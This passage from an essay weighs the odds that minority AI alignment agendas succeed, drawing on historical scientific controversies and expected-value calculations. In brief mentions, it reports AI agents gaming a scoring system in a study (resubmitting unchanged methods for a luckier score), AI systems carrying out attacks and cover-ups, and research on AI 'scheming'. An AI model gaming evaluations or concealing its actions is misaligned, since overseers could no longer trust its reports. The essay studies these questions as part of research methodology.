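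Alexander gives the field credit for accepting the idea, which makes sense only if the idea is right or at least deserves to be taken seriously. Fields also take up bad ideas quickly, as hundreds of laboratories did with cold fusion in the spring of 1989. And AI became far more powerful in these years, which would have drawn students, money and attention to AI risk whether or not the worst predictions were correct. The growth is therefore only weak evidence for those predictions.

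The new supporters are also less independent of one another than their number suggests. Much of the money comes from a small circle of donors, and many of the researchers live in the same few cities and are friends, colleagues or partners. Transformer describes a paper that compares research on "scheming", the idea that an AI might secretly work against its makers, with attempts 50 years ago to teach language to apes. The ape researchers cared a great deal about their subject and read too much into what the animals did. The paper takes the risk of scheming seriously and calls for stricter experiments for that reason.

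The claim has gained evidence as well as supporters. AI systems have done things that their makers plainly did not want, including the attacks and cover-ups that Anthropic's team now investigates. These incidents, which former sceptics can accept, support one part of the claim, that AI systems may not do what their designers intend. They are much weaker evidence that such failures will end in extinction.

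The claim about extinction is also unusually hard to vindicate. Geologists could change their minds as evidence confirmed continental drift. If AI does wipe out humanity, no former opponents will be left to admit they were wrong, and if people prevent it through precautions, sceptics will be able to say that there was never any danger.

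## How far the historical record applies to alignment

People who cite Wegener to defend a minority alignment agenda, or cold fusion to dismiss one, assume that past minority programmes were vindicated at some rate and that today's minority alignment agendas resemble those programmes. If both assumptions are true, the same rate applies to alignment.

Nobody has measured how often stubborn scientists turn out to be right. The partial evidence suggests that the rate is low, perhaps a few per cent for qualified people. Even an exact figure could mislead if applied to alignment, which differs from geology and medicine in some ways that raise the odds and others that lower them.

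### Less time

Three of the four vindicated programmes took about forty years or more to win over their fields, and the fourth, the theory that bacteria cause ulcers, took as little as ten. Geologists who were slow to accept continental drift could still accept it later.

Researchers may have to show that an alignment idea works before companies build the systems that need it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They moved their dates earlier mainly because METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though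 METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such forecasts far exceed what AI does in practice. He compares the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length extrapolated from METR's tests, which is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found nearly all of them too slow. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Eighteen months is a short test, but Todd's result is a reason not to dismiss the early dates. A researcher can't know her deadline, so she has to plan for a range of them.

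Delays in alignment could also be shorter than the historical ones. Scientists spent much of that time waiting for an instrument, and opinion often changed within a few years once it existed. A safety method can be useful before the whole field accepts it, if the company training the next system adopts it. Lykoudis similarly treated ulcer patients with antibiotics for years while the medical profession ignored him. A deadline therefore does less harm to an agenda that can offer a usable method early than to one that must first complete a theory, as agent foundations must.

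### Tests that may not arrive

Geologists eventually had magnetometers, and ulcer researchers had antibiotic trials. Alignment researchers may have to do without anything as decisive.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written at the UK government's AI Security Institute, accepts that scientists have often judged badly. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed in the aether, an invisible medium that supposedly carried light, although they had no evidence for it. The paper explains that physics recovered because experiments keep exposing such mistakes, and that fields with claims that are harder to check, such as psychology, correct themselves less well.

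The direct test of alignment would be to deploy a very capable AI and see whether it misbehaves, which could be catastrophic. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and measurements of what happens inside a network, and must judge how far the results carry over to the system they care about. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) adds that a 99.9 per cent success rate is excellent in most of AI, but in alignment the remaining 0.1 per cent could include a catastrophic failure.

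The substitutes are also hard to combine. Support from several independent lines of evidence best distinguished the vindicated programmes from the others. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment results tend to share assumptions and methods, and that when AI agents do the research, the agents also share the same training. Ten such results may provide little more evidence than one.

*Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* describes a further difficulty for agent foundations. Scientists check a theory by its predictions, but a mathematical theorem need only follow from its axioms. A theorem about idealised agents can therefore be correct without describing any machine that anyone will build.

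How much all this matters depends on the agenda. Cammarata's claim about neurons concerns models that already exist, so a sceptic can test it now. Claims about AI far more capable than any existing system cannot yet be tested, much like continental drift in 1930, but in their case the instrument that could test them is the dangerous system itself. Without a test, failure is also hard to establish, so such agendas are more likely to stay unresolved for a long time than to be vindicated or clearly wasted.

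### A young field with cheap experiments

The majority view in alignment rests on less accumulated work than the majority view in geology did. American geologists in the 1920s had continent-wide gravity surveys and decades of mapping. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of full-time technical AI safety researchers doubled between 2022 and 2025, so at least half of those in 2025 had no more than about three years of full-time experience. In AE Studio's slightly older poll, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, alignment researchers did not think that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well.

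A weak majority view is more likely to be wrong, but this raises the chance that any particular dissenter is right by much less. A geologist in 1930 who gave a 10 per cent chance to the majority being wrong about fixed continents could assign most of that 10 per cent to the one main alternative, that continents move. Suppose the majority view in alignment has a 60 per cent chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, exactly one of 20 equally plausible minority agendas is right. Each agenda then has a 3 per cent chance of being right.

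The falling cost of experiments helps minority agendas more directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known faults in small language models, such as deception and flattering agreement with the user. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. The study also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to propose a method. The researchers submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

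An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while a researcher cost $150. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would therefore cost $960, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours, although the agents also need processors to train the models. The contest was not quite fair, because the people could not revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. It still shows that trying a neglected training method has become cheap. Du Toit, by contrast, needed an American foundation to pay for his expedition to compare the rocks of two continents.

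AI saves researchers the most work where a good benchmark already exists, and some alignment agendas are unpopular partly because nobody knows how to score progress on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

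Mathematical agendas may gain less from automated proofs than one would expect. *Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe*, by a researcher who uses mathematics to look for ideas about AI safety, argues that nobody really has an account of how even a machine that produced proofs on demand would lead to a safe superintelligence. The researcher adds that yes-or-no answers to all of their conjectures would not speed up the work much, because the ideas for the next conjectures come from the proofs. In reply to a 2026 forum question, *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a theorist reported that AI had greatly sped up coding and simple experiments. For new theory it was still mostly a better search engine, though the theorist was still trying out two newer models.

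Tests that are easy to run can also make a bad idea look good. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs. Some agents, for example, resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about mistakes that nobody catches. Training rewards AI systems for work that human judges approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be those that people are worst at spotting.

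### When a long shot pays

The numbers in this calculation are invented for illustration. Suppose that a minority agenda has a 5 per cent chance of being right, and that a quarter of vindications arrive in time to be useful. The chance of a useful success is 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, which is 1.25 per cent, or one in 80. If failure leaves nothing behind, the work pays only if success is worth more than 80 times its cost. In general, if *p* is the chance of being right and *t* is the share of vindications that arrive in time, the work pays when

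value of success ÷ cost > 1 / (*p* × *t*)

One of the four vindicated programmes was accepted within ten years, and none within two. This suggests that a correct programme has roughly a one-in-four chance of being accepted before a deadline ten years away.

| Chance of being right | Share arriving in time | Chance of useful success | Success must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 1.25% | 80 times the cost |
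| 5% | 100% (no deadline) | 5% | 20 times the cost |
| 5% | 5% | 0.25% | 400 times the cost |
| 2% | 25% | 0.5% | 200 times the cost |
| 19% | 25% | 4.75% | 21 times the cost |
| 0.1% | 25% | 0.025% | 4,000 times the cost |

The last two rows use the invented rates given earlier for qualified specialists and for people with no training. Switching between these reference classes changes the threshold about 190-fold, compared with 20-fold for the change in deadline.

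The threshold of 80 also depends on other inputs. If a failed effort still yields results worth half its cost, the threshold falls to about 40. If AI agents cut the cost to a tenth, success has to be worth only 8 times the original cost. But if there is an even chance that somebody else would have found the same thing in time, the threshold doubles to 160.

If the danger is real, success on a minority agenda might prevent human extinction, which is worth vastly more than 80 times a few salaries. But the same argument would justify every alignment agenda, including the mainstream ones and the hopeless ones, so a researcher should ask which agenda gains more from one additional person. Suppose that 300 people on a mainstream agenda have a 30 per cent chance of success between them, an average of 0.1 per cent each. If five people are enough to give the minority agenda its 1.25 per cent chance,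 they contribute an average of 0.25 per cent each. On these figures a few people should work on the minority agenda, even though it will almost certainly fail.

The same reasoning does not justify moving the whole field. Suppose that more teams of five join the minority agenda, and that each has an independent one-in-four chance of succeeding in time if the idea is right. The second team raises the chance of success by 0.94 percentage points, so success must be worth at least 107 times that team's cost to justify adding it. The tenth adds less than 0.1 points, so success must be worth more than 1,000 times its cost. The total chance can never exceed 5 per cent, the chance that the idea is right, however many people join. Ten teams on this agenda would have a 4.7 per cent chance of at least one success in time, compared with about 12 per cent if they worked on ten equally promising, independent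 agendas.

Simulations also suggest that keeping some variety helps. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, modelled communities of scientists who collect data, build theories and copy parts of one another's theories. When the scientists strongly preferred to copy the theories that seemed to fit the data best, they discarded bad theories efficiently but explored fewer possibilities and failed to find better ones. They also overestimated how good their theories were, and did so more on harder problems. Simulated scientists are much simpler than real ones, so the result supports variety in general but doesn't show how many people a funder should support.

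### Deferring to the majority

Some people close to the AI safety community think its members defer too little to majority opinion. They compare expert opinion to the stock market, which is often wrong but which few investors beat. They argue that finding one real mistake takes a long study of the majority's reasons, and that someone who rejects many expert views cannot have studied them all properly. These critics want more of the community's arguments to appear in academic journals, where unsympathetic specialists would examine them, and fewer on forums where most readers already agree. Others distrust the claim that AI is too different for past experience to apply, because people can use it to dismiss any inconvenient comparison without evidence.

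The opposing view is that a base rate from geology and medicine is almost no guide to alignment. Base rates work well for predicting how long Christmas shopping will take, because a person has a dozen past cases that resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other. A question about AI decades ahead has many possible reference classes, and the choice of class determines the answer. Someone who favours an agenda will compare it with theories that triumphed after ridicule, while an opponent will compare it with failed energy sources.

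This second position is right that the seven programmes have too little in common for a single rate to describe them. They also all differ from alignment in that the people who were wrong had decades to find out. But rejecting the base rate does not make a high credence reasonable. Supporters of an agenda would be left with only their own opinion of their argument, and Fleischmann, Lenat and Weber all had a high opinion of theirs. There is also a reason to start with a low credence that does not depend on history, which is that if many agendas compete and only a few can be right, most of them must be wrong.

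Deferring to the majority is sound advice about how confident to be in an idea, but it leaves open which majority to follow. Supporters of agent foundations disagree with most alignment researchers, whose own view most academics dismissed until recently. Someone who had deferred consistently in 2010 would not have worked on alignment. A researcher can also defer about what to believe and still pursue a minority idea.

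### Predictions, sceptics and stopping

The cases are more useful for suggesting working habits than for estimating odds. One habit is to write down predictions with dates. Lenat did this, but when a date passed he set a later one, so a prediction also needs a consequence if it fails.

A prediction also needs a fixed method of measurement. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete, half the time, software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By March Cotra already thought this much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026), because a new model had reached about 12 hours. That measurement was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tests contained few tasks that long. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according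 to Newsroom America. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities that matter for AI research as improving rapidly but getting harder to measure. A prediction therefore has to name the tasks that will count, because if the tests change, it may be impossible to tell whether the prediction came true.

A good prediction for an alignment agenda might be that by June 2028 its method will find hidden goals in at least seven of ten test models, up from four with the best existing method. Another team would plant the goals and keep them secret.

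That prediction also gives sceptics something to check, which is the second useful habit. Chen and colleagues took precautions that a small human team could copy. Each agent wrote a short paper about its method before training, and the system froze the paper so the agent could not adjust its explanation to fit the result. The agents never saw one of the benchmarks. A researcher with a minority view could publish such a description in advance and let a critic choose the hidden test. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* calls for open methods and systematic adversarial testing throughout the field. A funder could set aside part of each grant to pay a doubter, much as Bretz took a colleague to the scablands in 1952 to question every interpretation.

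Researchers and funders should also agree in advance on when to stop. Suppose a funder gives an idea a 5 per cent chance of being right and thinks that, if it is right, each year has a one-in-four chance of producing the promised result. Without a result, the funder's estimate that the idea is right falls to 3.8 per cent after one year, 2.9 per cent after two and 2.2 per cent after three. If the funder has decided to stop below 2.5 per cent, the grant ends after the third year. These numbers are guesses, but people who choose them at the start are not trying to justify years already spent.

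Stopping does less damage if others can use what the researcher leaves behind. Geologists could use Bretz's published evidence during his years away from the scablands, whereas Cycorp withdrew the public part of its knowledge base. A funder can require a grantee to publish the data, the code and an account of what failed, so that someone with a better instrument can resume the work.
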